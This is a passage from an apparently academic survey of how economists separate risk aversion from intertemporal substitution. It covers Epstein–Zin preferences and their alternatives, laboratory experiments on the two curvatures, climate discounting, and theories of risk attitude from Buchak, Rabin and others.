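If ψ is above 1, a higher γ makes 1 − θ larger, which strengthens the wish for early news along with the wish to hedge. Stanca's remedy is to add a constant, b, inside φ:

$$\varphi(x)=\frac{1-\eta}{\eta}\left(\frac{x}{1-\eta}+b\right)^{\eta}$$

Setting b = 0 gives Epstein–Zin preferences. A larger b makes A fall more slowly, and adjusting η can then restore the desired risk aversion.

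The coin programmes show how well this can work. In the earlier example, u was √c, φ was the square root and there was no discounting. The second row below keeps u and sets η = −3 and b = 5.25 so that A is unchanged at the average total of 3.

| φ | A | B | C | Value of hedging (B − A) | Value of early news (B − C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square root (Epstein–Zin) | 2.914 | 2.957 | 2.936 | 0.043 | 0.021 |
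| With the added constant | 2.917 | 2.958 | 2.957 | 0.041 | 0.001 |

The value of hedging hardly changes, but the value of early news almost disappears. The drawback is that attitudes to proportional risks now depend on the person's wealth, so economists lose the convenient property that choices scale with wealth. Stanca himself describes the separation as partial.

His analysis also changes the interpretation of the long-run risk model. Epstein and colleagues suggested that people penalise risks to long-run growth heavily because these risks take long to resolve. Stanca thinks the penalty comes from aversion to persistence, and that the wish for early news reduces it, since people at least learn about their future from a lasting shock. His reading fits the coin programmes, where A's early news makes up for part of its lack of hedging.

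Stanca also calculated what share of consumption a person would give up to remove the persistence of growth from Bansal and Yaron's economy. With ψ = 1, the share is about 30% if γ = 7.5 and 40% if γ = 10, which he considers far too much. These figures reflect more than correlation aversion, however. In that economy, a change in growth eventually moves consumption by almost 48 times its first monthly effect. Removing persistence therefore removes much of the risk, which even someone with additive preferences would give up some consumption to avoid.

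### Separation, timing and consistency

Kubler and colleagues explain that the standard models cannot combine, for every possible plan, three properties economists might want: γ and ψ vary freely, people do not care when they receive useless news, and plans are consistent. In Kreps and Porteus's recursion, people are indifferent to timing only in Uzawa's model and its additive special case, neither of which separates risk aversion from satiation.

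| Model | γ and ψ vary freely | Indifferent to timing | Consistent plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | No | Yes | Yes |
| Epstein–Zin | Yes, but timing attitudes change too | Only if γ = 1/ψ | Yes |
| Selden and Stux | Yes | Yes | Not in general |
| Kihlstrom and Mirman, ignoring the past | Yes | Yes | Not in general |

The conflict can disappear if we restrict the available plans. Investors who live entirely off their savings and follow Selden and Stux's formula keep to their plans if past events do not affect the certainty equivalent of their best return.

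Suppose that every dollar saved returns 40 cents or $1.60 each year, with equal probability, whatever happened before. Clara always values this return as much as a sure 90 cents. She has less money after a bad year than after a good one, but her prospects per dollar are the same, so she saves the same share of her wealth in both cases and never learns anything that would make her revise the plan.

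Selden and Stux's formula matches the Epstein–Zin formula in this setting because the two differ only on plans the investor cannot choose, such as one that reveals all future consumption early. For the same reason, they produce identical asset prices in an economy where consumption growth is independent from period to period. With γ = 10 and ψ = 1.5, an Epstein–Zin investor in such an economy would give up 9.5% of consumption for early news, while a Selden–Stux investor would give up nothing. The preference about timing therefore does not help explain those prices.

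When returns depend on the past, consistency fails, but the resulting loss may be modest. Kubler and colleagues compare an investor who can commit to the initial plan with one who chooses the best plan they will actually follow. In a thirty-year example with γ = 5 and ψ = 0.5, the loss is under 0.5% in one case where the safe rate moves between −10% and 10%. The largest losses, about 8%, occur when the safe rate moves between −30% and 30%. In the calibrated example with γ = 10 and ψ = 1.5, their detailed results show a loss of about 7%, not the 4% given in their introduction.

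These restricted settings exclude the long-run risk model, where the timing premium is most troubling. In that model, growth prospects change with the news, so returns depend on the past. Under Selden and Stux's formula, investors are also indifferent to correlation over time, whereas Stanca attributes much of the equity premium in the long-run risk model to aversion to such correlation. Kubler and colleagues leave open whether a long-run risk model based on the formula would still produce a large enough equity premium.

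## Laboratory tests of the separation, 2008 to 2026

In theory γ and 1/ψ can differ, but they might still be equal for most people, as they are for Ruth. Economists have tested this by offering people money that depends on dice or arrives on different dates. They can estimate how quickly utility flattens as a payment grows from choices between gambles, or from choices between sure payments spread over several dates. If people spent each payment when it arrived, the first estimate would measure γ and the second would measure 1/ψ.

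### Discount rates corrected with gambles

The first well-known experiment to collect both kinds of choice assumed that the two curvatures were equal. In *Eliciting Risk and Time Preferences*, Andersen, Harrison and colleagues (2008) measured how much Danish adults discount the future. Earlier studies had found very high discount rates, partly because they assumed that utility rises in a straight line with money. Someone who takes $100 now over $150 next year may be impatient, but the extra $50 may also matter little to them.

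The 253 participants in the Danish experiment chose between a payment of about 3,000 kroner (roughly $450) and a larger, later one, and they also chose between gambles. The economists estimated a utility curve from the choices between gambles and used it to interpret the choices over time. The estimated discount rate was 10% a year with this curve, compared with 25% when utility was assumed to be linear in money.

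To see what the correction does, suppose a person is indifferent between x now and y in a year, and judges the payments on their own. With the usual power function,

$$u(x)=\beta\,u(y),\qquad \beta=\left(\frac{x}{y}\right)^{1-\gamma}$$

If utility is linear, β = x/y. Correcting for the curvature of utility multiplies the logarithm of y/x by 1 − γ, so a larger γ means a lower discount rate. Cheung (2013), in *On the Elicitation of Time Preference under Conditions of Risk*, repeated the procedure with 81 Australian students, who earned about 20 Australian dollars from each part. Their choices between gambles implied a γ of 0.57, and the correction cut the estimated discount rate from 115% to 39%.

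The formula uses the γ measured from gambles, but it needs the curvature over time. Someone who, like Omar, values each dollar in a given year as much as the one before, and who is indifferent between $100 now and $121 next year, has a discount rate of 21%. If their γ is 1/2, the formula gives 10%. A lower and more plausible rate is therefore not evidence that the two curvatures are equal.

The Danish experiment's choices over time could not test the assumption, because each option paid on only one date. The ratio y/x from such choices depends on both impatience and curvature. To measure curvature over time directly, an experimenter has to offer options that pay on both dates and see whether people like to balance the payments.

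### Tokens and dice

Andreoni and Sprenger (2012), in *Risk Preferences Are Not Time Preferences*, ran an experiment with 80 undergraduates who lived on campus at the University of California, San Diego. In each of 84 decisions, students divided 100 tokens between a payment one week away and another four or eight weeks after that. A token was worth 20 cents on the later date and between 14 and 20 cents on the sooner one, so the tokens could earn up to $20. Students received the money from one decision, chosen at random, plus $5 on each date.

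In the first condition, both payments were certain. In the second, each had a 50% chance of arriving, and the experimenters rolled separate dice for the two payments as soon as the students had finished. The additive model predicts the same division of tokens in both conditions. Apart from a constant, the risk only halves the whole sum:

$$\tfrac12u(c_1)+\tfrac12\beta u(c_2)=\tfrac12\big[u(c_1)+\beta u(c_2)\big]$$

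Students put every token on one date in 81% of decisions when both payments were certain, but in only 26% with the dice. At the lowest interest rate, they put more tokens on the sooner date under certainty than under risk. As the rate rose, they moved tokens to the later date much faster under certainty, so at higher rates they put fewer on the sooner date than they did under risk. Only 15% of the students made identical choices in the two conditions. The fitted utility curve was almost straight under certainty and much more curved under risk.

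Andreoni and Sprenger concluded that risk preferences and time preferences differ, and suggested that the reason is a direct preference for certainty. In another comparison, either the sooner payment was certain and the later one had an 80% chance, or both chances were halved, to 50% and 40%. The additive model again predicted no difference, but students gave the sooner payment about 15 percentage points more of their budget when it was certain. When the later payment was certain instead, they shifted about 16 points towards it. When neither payment was certain, the additive model predicted their choices well.

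### A preference for certainty or a wish to hedge

Andreoni and Sprenger thought their results ruled out Epstein–Zin preferences, because the students learned the outcome of every roll before the first payment. This keeps preferences about the timing of news from affecting the students' choices, but a correlation-averse person still has a reason to split the tokens when there are two separate rolls.

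For example, suppose a sooner token is worth 16 cents and a later token 20 cents, and Omar cares only about the total he receives, including the two $5 payments. The table gives the guaranteed total that he finds as good as each plan.

| | All tokens later | Tokens split evenly |
|---|---|---|
| Both payments certain | $30.00 | $28.00 |
| 50% chance each, separate rolls | $17.32 | $17.82 |
| 50% chance of both, one roll | $17.32 | $16.73 |

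When both payments are certain, he puts everything on the later date because it pays more. With separate rolls, he prefers to split the tokens because he is then less likely to lose everything. With a single roll for both payments, splitting offers no protection, so he again puts everything on the later date.

Omar would also appear to love certainty in the other comparison. If the sooner payment is certain and the later one has an 80% chance of being paid, his best choice is to put every token on the sooner date. If the chances are 50% and 40%, he prefers an even split to putting every token on one date.

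*Identifying Time Preferences With Experiments* similarly argues that correlation aversion predicts the pattern in the data without a separate utility function for certainty. In 2015, the journal that had published the experiment printed several comments under its title. Miao and Zhong (2015) ran an experiment with more kinds of risk and found that choices supported a separation between risk attitude and substitution over time, not a preference for certainty. Epstein–Zin preferences were among the models that could account for their results. Epper and Fehr-Duda (2015) instead explained the splitting by proposing that people treat probabilities as larger or smaller than they are and apply these distorted probabilities to both payments together.

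Cheung tested the explanations in two ways. He first offered his 81 students choices between one sooner and one later payment, with and without a 50% risk. Nobody can hedge with a single payment, but someone with a different utility function for certainty might still choose differently. The students' choices were almost identical, with uncorrected discount rates of 115% and 114%. This counts against a general preference for certainty, but it does not show that γ equals 1/ψ, because Omar's choices would not change either.

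Cheung then repeated the token experiment with 63 other students and added a condition in which one roll decided both payments. The students earned 24 Australian dollars on average.

| | Both certain | 50% chance of both, one roll | 50% chance each, separate rolls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions with all tokens sooner | 19.8% | 14.9% | 5.1% |
| Decisions with all tokens later | 52.4% | 35.6% | 11.6% |
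| Average difference from the choice under certainty | – | 14.8 tokens | 29.7 tokens |

The first two columns would match if hedging were the whole explanation, and the last two would match if a preference for certainty were. The middle column is about halfway between the other two. Distorted probabilities do not explain the remaining half, because a single roll gives both payments the same weight, and Cheung left this part open. Whatever the full explanation is, the additive model fails to describe how these students value payments, because it predicts that all three columns will be the same.

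In their reply, Andreoni and Sprenger (2015) maintained that measures of risk preference cannot represent people's desire for smooth payments over time, and said the comments supported this. Miao and Zhong's results are consistent with that narrower claim.

### Comparing the two curvatures

The size of the gap is harder to establish than its existence. In the token experiments, the estimate depends heavily on the statistical method. When Cheung used Andreoni and Sprenger's statistical method, which fits the average choice, he found a curvature of 0.08 for certain payments and 0.20 for payments with separate risks. Another method, designed to explain the whole range of choices, gave −0.15 and 0.09. A negative figure would mean each extra dollar is worth more than the last. *Identifying Time Preferences With Experiments* reports a similar result from Andreoni and Sprenger's method of dividing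 tokens and calls it implausible. Almost nobody chose the average division, because most people put everything on one date or the other.

In 2013, Mohammed Abdellaoui, Han Bleichrodt and two co-authors measured utility under risk and over time in the same people, without using tokens. For risk, they asked what sure amount was as good as a gamble between two prizes. For time, they asked what single payment today was as good as a payment today plus another later. They found more curvature under risk than over time, and no correlation between the two measures.

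Cheung (2019), in *Eliciting Utility Curvature in Time Preference*, objected that these two questions are not equivalent because they measure the curve over different ranges of money. The sure amount must lie between the gamble's two prizes, but the single payment today may be larger than either of the payments it replaces. For example, someone might answer $140 for a gamble between $100 and $200, but $280 for $100 today plus $200 next year.

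Cheung's own design uses the same amounts to test choices about risk and about time. In the risk task, people work down a list of choices between a gamble that pays 17 or 20 Australian dollars and one that pays 1 or 38. The chance of each gamble's larger prize rises from 10% to 100% down the list. In the time task, the first option pays $17 in a week and $20 later, and the second pays $1 in a week and $38 later. Choosing the second means giving up $16 in a week for an extra $18 later. The wait between the two payments shrinks from 27 weeks to nothing down the list, so the annual return rises from about 25% to past several hundred per cent.

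One such list cannot separate impatience from a wish for balanced payments, so Cheung used several. The option with more money sooner was the more balanced one in some lists and the less balanced one in others. A person with a straight utility curve would switch at the same return in every list. Participants favoured balanced payments, but only slightly. The curvature over time was about a tenth of the curvature under risk, and the two were uncorrelated across people. When Cheung forced the two curvatures to be equal, as the Danish correction does, the model predicted choices over time poorly because it implied too strong a wish for balance.

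This is the cleanest comparison of the two curvatures because the amounts, format and statistical method are the same for both. It suggests that most people are more like Omar than like Ruth or Clara, at least when choosing between payments of up to $38.

### Correlation aversion and stochastic impatience

The finding that participants split their tokens is only indirect evidence of correlation aversion. For a direct test, Andersen, Harrison and colleagues (2018) offered Danish adults choices between lotteries that paid out on more than one date. They rejected the additive model and found that people were averse to correlation. Lanier, Miao and colleagues (2020) say in *Intertemporal Consumption with Risk* that the sample represented the adult population, which is a clear advantage over experiments with students. However, the estimates assume a particular form of Kihlstrom and Mirman's model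 for each group of people.

Lanier and his co-authors avoided this assumption. They gave each of 103 participants 100 tokens to spend on four assets, each of which paid on one side of a coin, heads or tails, and on one date, in one week or nine. Each unit paid 0.20 Singapore dollars, or about 15 US cents. The prices varied across 41 decisions, one of which counted for payment. Someone who holds the asset that pays on heads in one week can hedge by buying the one that pays on tails in nine weeks.

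The researchers then measured how close each person's choices came to fitting any utility function with a given property. The measure is the share of the budget the person used efficiently. A score of 95% means the person could have done equally well with 5% less money.

| Properties required of the utility function | Participants above 95% efficiency |
|---|---|
| Impatience, and equal treatment of heads and tails | Almost 80% |
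| Indifference to correlation | 22.3% |
| Impatience, equal treatment and correlation aversion | More than 75% |

Adding correlation aversion therefore hardly worsens the fit, while requiring indifference to correlation makes it much worse. All the dice and coin results came at the end of the session, so preferences about the timing of news cannot explain this difference. Together with the Danish results, the difference in fit is strong evidence against additive utility over payments.

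The experiment was also the first to test stochastic impatience, the preference for pairing the larger gain with the earlier date. Everyone who passed the 95% mark in the table's first row still passed when the test also required stochastic impatience. Dillenberger and colleagues, who proposed their single-question test in 2025, cite this as evidence that people have the property. Lanier and his co-authors are reasonably more cautious. Their test shows only that choices were compatible with stochastic impatience, and a requirement that excludes nobody may have been easy to meet. The experiment also used single payments over nine weeks, whereas the question Dillenberger and colleagues proposed concerns permanent changes in consumption.

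Suppose a person can receive a fixed prize in two months or let a coin toss decide whether it comes in one month or three. The additive model implies that the person will prefer the toss. With a discount factor of 0.9 a month, for example, the toss is worth 0.8145 of the prize and the certain date 0.81. Dillenberger, Gottlieb, Ortoleva and Patrick DeJarnette found experimentally in 2020 that most people do not consistently prefer such tosses. They also proved that, in a broad class of models, this pattern is incompatible with stochastic impatience. If people show both the pattern and stochastic impatience, economists will need a model outside that class.

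Correlation aversion and stochastic impatience can coexist under the Epstein–Zin formula if γ lies between 1/ψ and 1. Cheung's results for payments fit this range, since he estimated a γ of 0.57 in one experiment and found much less curvature over time in another. Many finance models use a γ of 10, which is outside the range.

### Paying for early news

The Epstein–Zin formula also predicts that people whose γ is greater than 1/ψ will prefer early resolution of uncertainty. In 2014 Alexander Brown and Hwagyun Kim reported that most of their participants preferred early resolution and most had a γ greater than 1/ψ. This is a weak test of the formula, because the same result would appear if most people had both traits for unrelated reasons.

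A stronger test is to check the predictions person by person, as Thomas Meissner and Philipp Pfeiffer did in 2022. They measured each participant's timing premium, which is how much the participant would give up for early news, and separately measured attitudes to risk and time. They then used those attitudes to calculate the premium that the Epstein–Zin formula predicts. Kubler and colleagues report that the observed and predicted premiums were negatively correlated.

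Errors in measuring γ and ψ would normally weaken a positive correlation, but would not reverse it. About 40% of participants were also indifferent to the timing of news. Under the Epstein–Zin formula, each of them would need a γ exactly equal to 1/ψ, which is hard to believe when the two curvatures are uncorrelated across people. This is much stronger evidence against the formula than against the idea of separation, because people can treat risk and uneven consumption differently without caring when they hear news, as in Kihlstrom and Mirman's model or Selden and Stux's.

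### Payments and consumption

Most of these experiments pay money, but γ and ψ describe preferences over consumption. Someone who can borrow and save does not have to spend a payment when it arrives. If a student can do both at 5% a year, they should put every token on the later date whenever the experiment pays more than 5%, and borrow if they want to spend sooner. The lowest positive rate in Andreoni and Sprenger's experiment was 38% a year, so the student would choose the later date at every positive rate, whatever their ψ, and would seem to have a straight utility curve over time.

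This could explain why laboratory estimates of curvature over time are close to zero, while studies of household spending find a ψ of around 0.3 to 0.4, which implies a curvature of about 3. But participants do not fully behave this way. In Cheung's token experiment, they still allocated an average of 41 tokens to the sooner date when waiting five weeks earned a return of 5%, or 66% a year.

Estimates of risk aversion have a similar problem. A person who consumes $50,000 a year and has a γ of 10 should pay only about one cent to avoid a coin toss for $10. People in experiments are far more cautious, so they must be judging the stakes apart from the rest of their money. A γ of 0.57 for a $20 prize is therefore weak evidence about γ for a year's consumption.

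*Risk preferences may be time preferences*, another comment on Andreoni and Sprenger, argues that the two confused income with consumption and that their results fit the additive model. For example, suppose that coin tosses will set Ruth's income at $20,000 or $80,000 in each of two years, that she learns the results at the start, and that she can move money between the years without interest. If both years have the same result, she has a total of $160,000 or $40,000 to spread evenly, which is as good to her as a sure $40,000 a year. If the results always offset each other, she can consume $50,000 in both years. She strongly prefers the second arrangement, even though she does not care about correlation in consumption.

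Aversion to correlated payments is therefore compatible with additive utility over consumption. But the payments in the experiments are tiny compared with a person's wealth, and for stakes of $20, Ruth would hardly care about correlation. This defence of additive utility works only if participants treat their winnings as a separate budget, which is not part of the standard additive model of lifetime consumption.

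There is also some evidence that people treat payments as consumption. Lanier and his co-authors cite Yoram Halevy's argument that people tend to spend more when they receive a modest amount of extra income. Cheung et al. (2020) offered money and food to 697 low-income Chinese high school students and found a strong bias towards immediate rewards for both. The two biases were moderately correlated across students. Someone who could freely borrow and save would have no reason to show such a bias for money. But students from poor families may have little access to credit, and the experiment measured impatience rather than curvature. To measure γ and ψ for consumption itself, researchers would need to offer the same people both gambles and sure plans over goods they must consume on the day they receive them.

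## Satisfaction or consumption as the scale for risk attitudes, 1994 to 2026

Even if economists could measure γ and ψ exactly, they could still disagree about how much someone dislikes risk. Suppose a coin toss will set Edith's consumption for life at $20,000 or $80,000 a year. She has γ = 10 and ψ = 1.5, a common pair in asset-pricing models, and finds the toss as good as a sure $21,600 a year. Hugo also has γ = 10 and gives the same answer, but he fits the additive model, so his ψ is 0.1.

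To put both on a scale of satisfaction, assume that lifetime satisfaction is the sum of each year's satisfaction. Their choices between sure plans then show how satisfaction rises with consumption. Edith's satisfaction follows the cube root of consumption. Hugo's flattens so quickly that $21,600 gives him a level of satisfaction halfway between those from $20,000 and $80,000.

| | Edith | Hugo |
|---|---|---|
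| Certainty equivalent of the toss | $21,600 | $21,600 |
| Consumption halfway up the satisfaction scale | $43,300 | $21,600 |
| Premium due to satiation | $6,700 | $28,400 |
| Premium due to intrinsic risk aversion | $21,700 | $0 |

In *Once Upon a Time Preference*, Traeger (2012) uses the term intertemporal risk aversion for the attitude that Edith has and Hugo lacks, and tests for it using only choices. Suppose a worker is indifferent between a two-year contract with a short holiday each year and one with a long holiday in the first year and none in the second. The worker can then choose either contract or a lottery with an even chance of a long holiday followed by a short one, or a short holiday followed by none. If satisfaction adds up over the years, the lottery has the same average satisfaction as either contract, so a worker who prefers the contracts is averse to risk in satisfaction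 itself.

Traeger also defines a coefficient in the same way as γ, with satisfaction in place of consumption. Let V be the steady consumption that is as good as Edith's plan. Her total satisfaction is proportional to V^(1−1/ψ), but when she faces a risk she averages V^(1−γ)/(1−γ). In terms of satisfaction, this is a power function with the exponent θ = (1 − γ)/(1 − 1/ψ), and its relative risk aversion is 1 − θ:

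$$1-\theta=\frac{\gamma-1/\psi}{1-1/\psi}=\frac{10-2/3}{1/3}=28$$

The numerator is the part of γ that is not due to satiation. The denominator converts consumption into satisfaction; a 1% rise in consumption raises Edith's satisfaction by only a third of a percent. Hugo's γ equals his 1/ψ, so his coefficient is zero.

As Traeger points out, the figure of 28 depends on where the satisfaction scale has its zero, so it does not mean that Edith is nearly three times as cautious as she would appear from γ. The calculation above puts zero satisfaction at zero consumption. If we put it at $10,000 a year instead, Edith's coefficient at $50,000 falls to about 12, although none of her choices has changed. We don't have to choose a zero for γ, because consumption has a natural one.

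A policy analyst needs γ to work out how much consumption Edith would give up to avoid the toss. The satisfaction scale shows whether she would also give up average satisfaction. Suppose the alternative is a sure $30,000 a year, which both Edith and Hugo prefer to the toss. A regulator who maximised average satisfaction would agree with Hugo but overrule Edith, because the toss gives her the same average satisfaction as a sure $43,300 a year.

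### Caution and impatience

Traeger uses the satisfaction scale to argue that a rational planner should not discount the future merely because it is later. One of his axioms requires the planner to rank gambles the same way next year as this year. Another requires the planner to be indifferent to when it receives news it cannot use, because Traeger thinks it irrational to pay for such information.

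Given the usual axioms and satisfaction that adds up over time, each of these requirements leads to an exponential attitude to risk in satisfaction, with a constant coefficient k. For the ranking of gambles to stay the same from year to year, k must apply to next year's satisfaction before discounting. For the timing of news not to matter, k must apply to the discounted total, so the coefficient on next year's satisfaction is only βk, where β is the discount factor. Both can hold only if β = 1 or k = 0, so a planner who meets both requirements and dislikes risk in satisfaction cannot be impatient.

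Such a planner still gives the future less weight when it is more uncertain, and more weight as knowledge improves. The argument doesn't apply to Edith, since Epstein–Zin preferences generally violate both axioms. Hansen and Sargent's model keeps impatience by dropping indifference to timing, so the conclusion depends on how strong the case is against paying for information one can't use.

### Who may choose the numbers

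In climate economics, these parameters affect how much people should give up now to protect later generations. If we ignore risk, the usual discount rate is δ + ηg, where δ is impatience, g is the growth rate of consumption and η is the curvature of additive utility, which equals both γ and 1/ψ. With δ = 0, growth of 2% and η = 2/3, a sure benefit of $1 million in a hundred years is worth about $264,000 today. An analyst who raised η to 10 to reflect people's caution about risk would value the same benefit at less than a cent.

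Economists disagree about who may set parameters such as δ. The Stern Review, a report for the British government published in 2007, chose a low δ on moral grounds. William Nordhaus criticized this choice as "Government House utilitarianism", and Martin Weitzman said that economists should not confuse their own preferences with other people's. On this view, analysts should infer the parameters from how people save and invest.

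Kelleher and Wagner (2018), in *Prescriptivism, Risk Aversion, and Intertemporal Substitution in Climate Economics*, reply that inferring the parameters from behaviour does not keep moral reasoning out. The additive formula rests on axioms that people often violate, so economists must already defend it by argument. They then need to explain why they may choose axioms by argument but not parameters. Even if the parameters do describe behaviour, a ranking based on them is only one input to deciding what a government ought to do.

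The same applies to Epstein–Zin preferences, which some climate economists have adopted because they match financial markets better. Kelleher and Wagner's main objection is that the formula treats humanity as a single person. One parameter has to represent both individual and social risk aversion, and another has to represent a dislike of both ups and downs within a life and inequality between generations. The formula also cannot show that a policy helps some people and harms others, or changes how many people will live.

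They suggest that a better way to separate these attitudes is to rank policies by

$$\sum_s p_s\,H\!\left(\sum_i G\big(U_i(C_{is})\big)\right)$$

where p_s is the probability of outcome s and C_is is person i's lifetime consumption in that outcome. U describes each person's attitude to risk in their own life, G describes society's aversion to inequality, and H describes its aversion to risk. This formula has costs too. If G is curved, society may reject a prospect that is better for one person and equally good for everyone else. If H is curved, the best policy for the future may depend on how well off people were who are already dead.

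### Risk attitude in the weighting of probabilities

In 1994 Wakker sought a single measure of utility that has meaning independently of risk. He let utility measure satisfaction and put the rest of a person's risk attitude into how they weight probabilities. Buchak's *Risk and Tradeoffs* defends a theory of this kind as an account of rational choice. She contrasts Alice, who needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket, with Bob, who would enjoy a second $50 as much as the first but wants to be sure of getting something. Both prefer a sure $50 to an even chance of $100, but like Ruth and Omar they have different reasons. Bob's reason concerns the gamble as a whole.

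For a gamble with two outcomes, Buchak's theory starts with the utility of the worse one and adds a share of the possible improvement:

$$u(\text{worse})+r(p)\,\big[u(\text{better})-u(\text{worse})\big]$$

Here p is the probability of the better outcome. Expected utility is the case in which r(p) = p. If we take satisfaction as utility, the answers to the toss between $20,000 and $80,000 correspond to an r(1/2) of 1/2 for Ruth, about 0.41 for Nadia and 1/3 for Omar.

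The theory also allows choices that no vNM function can represent. Most people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Most also prefer a sure $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. If the utility of nothing is zero, both comparisons depend on whether 10% of the utility of $5 million exceeds 11% of the utility of $1 million, so the two preferences contradict each other under expected utility. Maurice Allais published this paradox in 1953. Under Buchak's rule, both preferences follow if, for example, r(p) = p² and $5 million has twice the utility of $1 million.

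This account of Omar differs from the earlier one in its predictions. If he averages the logarithm of income, he values a toss between $45,000 and $55,000 at about $49,700. If his utility is linear and r(1/2) = 1/3, he values it at about $48,300. An experimenter can therefore test whether probability weighting explains his caution. But even if it explains some of his caution, the curve u need not measure satisfaction, because a person could weight probabilities and also have an aversion to risk that affects the shape of u. Wakker and Buchak rule this out by assumption.

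### Refusals of small bets

Small bets seem to favour Buchak's kind of theory. Suppose a person turns down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, whatever their wealth. If they maximise expected utility with a concave function of wealth, w, then

$$110\,u'(w+110)\le100\,u'(w-100)$$

The utility of another dollar must therefore fall by at least an eleventh each time wealth rises by $210. After a gain of $21,000, another dollar is worth less than 1/13,000 of what it was. Rabin proved in 2000 that such a person would also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any amount, however large.

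The argument also works if the person refuses the small bet only at some levels of wealth. *What is Risk Aversion?* quotes another of Rabin's cases, in which someone refuses an even chance of losing $100 or winning $125 whenever their wealth is below $300,000. With $290,000, they must then refuse an even chance of losing $600 or winning $36 billion. Nobody's satisfaction from extra money falls that quickly, so satiation cannot explain why people refuse small bets.

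Rabin's argument counts equally against intrinsic risk aversion that works by making u concave, because the proof requires only that u is concave, whatever the reason. It therefore rules out the logarithmic Omar's reason for refusing small bets as well as Ruth's. Under Buchak's rule, by contrast, someone with linear utility and r(1/2) = 1/3 refuses a coin flip that risks $100 to win $110, but accepts one that risks $1,000 to win anything over $2,000.

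James Cox and Vjollca Sadiraj replied in 2006 that Rabin had refuted only one version of expected utility. The axioms allow a prize to be either a person's total wealth or the income from a single bet. If a dollar lost counts for 1.2 times as much as a dollar gained, a person will refuse to risk $100 for $110 on a coin flip at every level of wealth but will risk $1,000 for $1,250. Refusing the small bet at every level of wealth has no absurd consequences here, because utility depends on the income from the bet and not on wealth.

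The reply is correct about the axioms, but satiation still cannot explain aversion to small risks. Losing $100 hardly changes what most people consume over a lifetime, so a utility of income that bends at zero must describe something other than satiation, such as a dislike of losses. Rabin thought loss aversion was part of the explanation.

### Valuing chances themselves

In *What is Risk Aversion?*, Orri Stefánsson and Richard Bradley agree with Buchak that a dislike of risk differs from satiation, but object that she makes it neither a belief nor a desire. They consider it a desire, because someone who dislikes risk wants safer prospects and acts to get them, for example by hedging. They therefore treat chances as things that people value, alongside money and other goods. Even if $50 is worth half as much to someone as $100, an even chance of $100 may be worth less to them than $50. People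 may also value chances of different goods differently. A professional gambler, for example, may be neutral about risks to his money but very careful with his health.

Stefánsson and Bradley's theory also covers cases where people do not know the odds. Suppose one coin is fair, another has either two heads or two tails, and a bet on heads pays $10. Someone who has no idea which kind the second coin is may be equally confident of heads with either coin, yet most people prefer to bet on the fair one. Buchak's formula gives both bets the same value. In Stefánsson and Bradley's theory, the fair coin offers a chance of one half, while the other offers a chance of either one or zero. Someone who values an increase in the chance from zero to one half more than an increase from one half to one will prefer the fair coin.

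This creates a difficulty for Omar. Suppose an even chance of a prize is worth a third of the prize to him. He thinks his chance of winning with the mysterious coin is equally likely to be one or zero, so that bet is worth half the prize. He should therefore prefer the mysterious coin, which is odd for someone who hates risk. If people prefer the fair coin to the mysterious one, and a sure $5 to a bet on the fair coin, the theory implies some satiation, because the fair bet must be worth more than half as much to them as $10, and $5 must be worth more still.

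Answers about gambles with known odds show how people trade chances for money, but not how the value of either rises as a person has more of it. For example, in the data that Stefánsson and Bradley discuss, the median person found an even chance of $100 as good as a sure $36.

### An imaginary yardstick

Alaoui and Penta return to expected utility and ask what it would take to tell whether a concave utility curve reflects satiation or dislike of risk. They introduce a second good, y, as a yardstick for the value of money. When there is no risk, a person ranks combinations of money, m, and the yardstick by f(m) + y, so f(m) is the amount of y that is worth as much as m. The yardstick must also be neutral, meaning that owning more of it does not change how the person ranks gambles on money.

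Together with the vNM axioms, these assumptions almost determine the attitude to risk. Giving someone more of the yardstick adds the same amount to the value of every outcome. Since the ranking of gambles must not change, the person must treat a risk in value the same way whether the outcomes are all low or all high. Only straight lines and exponential functions have this property, so

$$u(m)=g(f(m)),\qquad g(x)=\frac{1-e^{-\alpha x}}{\alpha}$$

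with g(x) = x when α = 0. A positive α means a dislike of risk in value, which Alaoui and Penta call "pure risk". Writing αu and αf for the absolute risk aversion of u and f, which is minus the second derivative divided by the first, they obtain

$$\alpha_u(m)=\alpha f'(m)+\alpha_f(m)$$

Multiplying this by m gives the earlier division of γ into satiation and intrinsic risk aversion, except that a single number now describes the attitude to risk in value.

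Gambles on money still reveal only the sum of the two. If satisfaction is ln m and α = 2, then γ = 2 + 1 = 3, and the vNM function u is −1/(2m²), apart from a constant. The vNM function is the same if α = 0 and satisfaction itself is −1/(2m²), a curve that starts steeper and flattens faster than ln m.

| | Satisfaction ln m, α = 2 | Satisfaction −1/(2m²), α = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| γ | 3 | 3 |
| Certainty equivalent of $20,000 or $80,000 | $27,400 | $27,400 |
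| Income halfway up the satisfaction scale | $40,000 | $27,400 |
| Value of a rise from $20,000 to $40,000, compared with a rise from $40,000 to $80,000 | Equal | Four times as great |

The only way to separate these cases is to measure how much of y, the yardstick, the person would give up for each rise in income. Alaoui and Penta suggest using a real good that comes close to the ideal yardstick.

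They think the scale for firms is money. A firm that maximises profit values each dollar equally, so f(m) = m, but it can still dislike risk and buy insurance. Economists have usually assumed that such a firm must be neutral to risk, which confuses its ranking of sure profits with its ranking of gambles. The theory makes the testable prediction that a firm should pay the same amount to avoid a given gamble whether its profits are high or low.

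### Constant caution and Harsanyi's theorem

Dietrich (*Economic Theory*, September 2026) reaches the same exponential form without a second good. He assumes that a person's attitude to risk in welfare is the same at every level of welfare. If an even chance of welfare 1 or 2 is as good as 1.4 for certain, then an even chance of 2 or 3 must be as good as 2.4. He argues that this attitude is a stable trait of character, since some people are cautious and others reckless whatever their situation.

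Constancy alone leaves many possible measures of welfare. Dietrich selects one by adding that situations can be arbitrarily good or bad, so welfare takes every value from minus infinity to infinity. A third assumption fixes the units by setting welfare to 0 and its slope to 1 at a reference point such as the poverty line. If U is vNM utility with the same zero and slope, welfare is

$$W=\frac{\ln(1+\rho U)}{\rho}$$

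where a negative ρ means aversion to risk in welfare, so ρ has the opposite sign to Alaoui and Penta's α.

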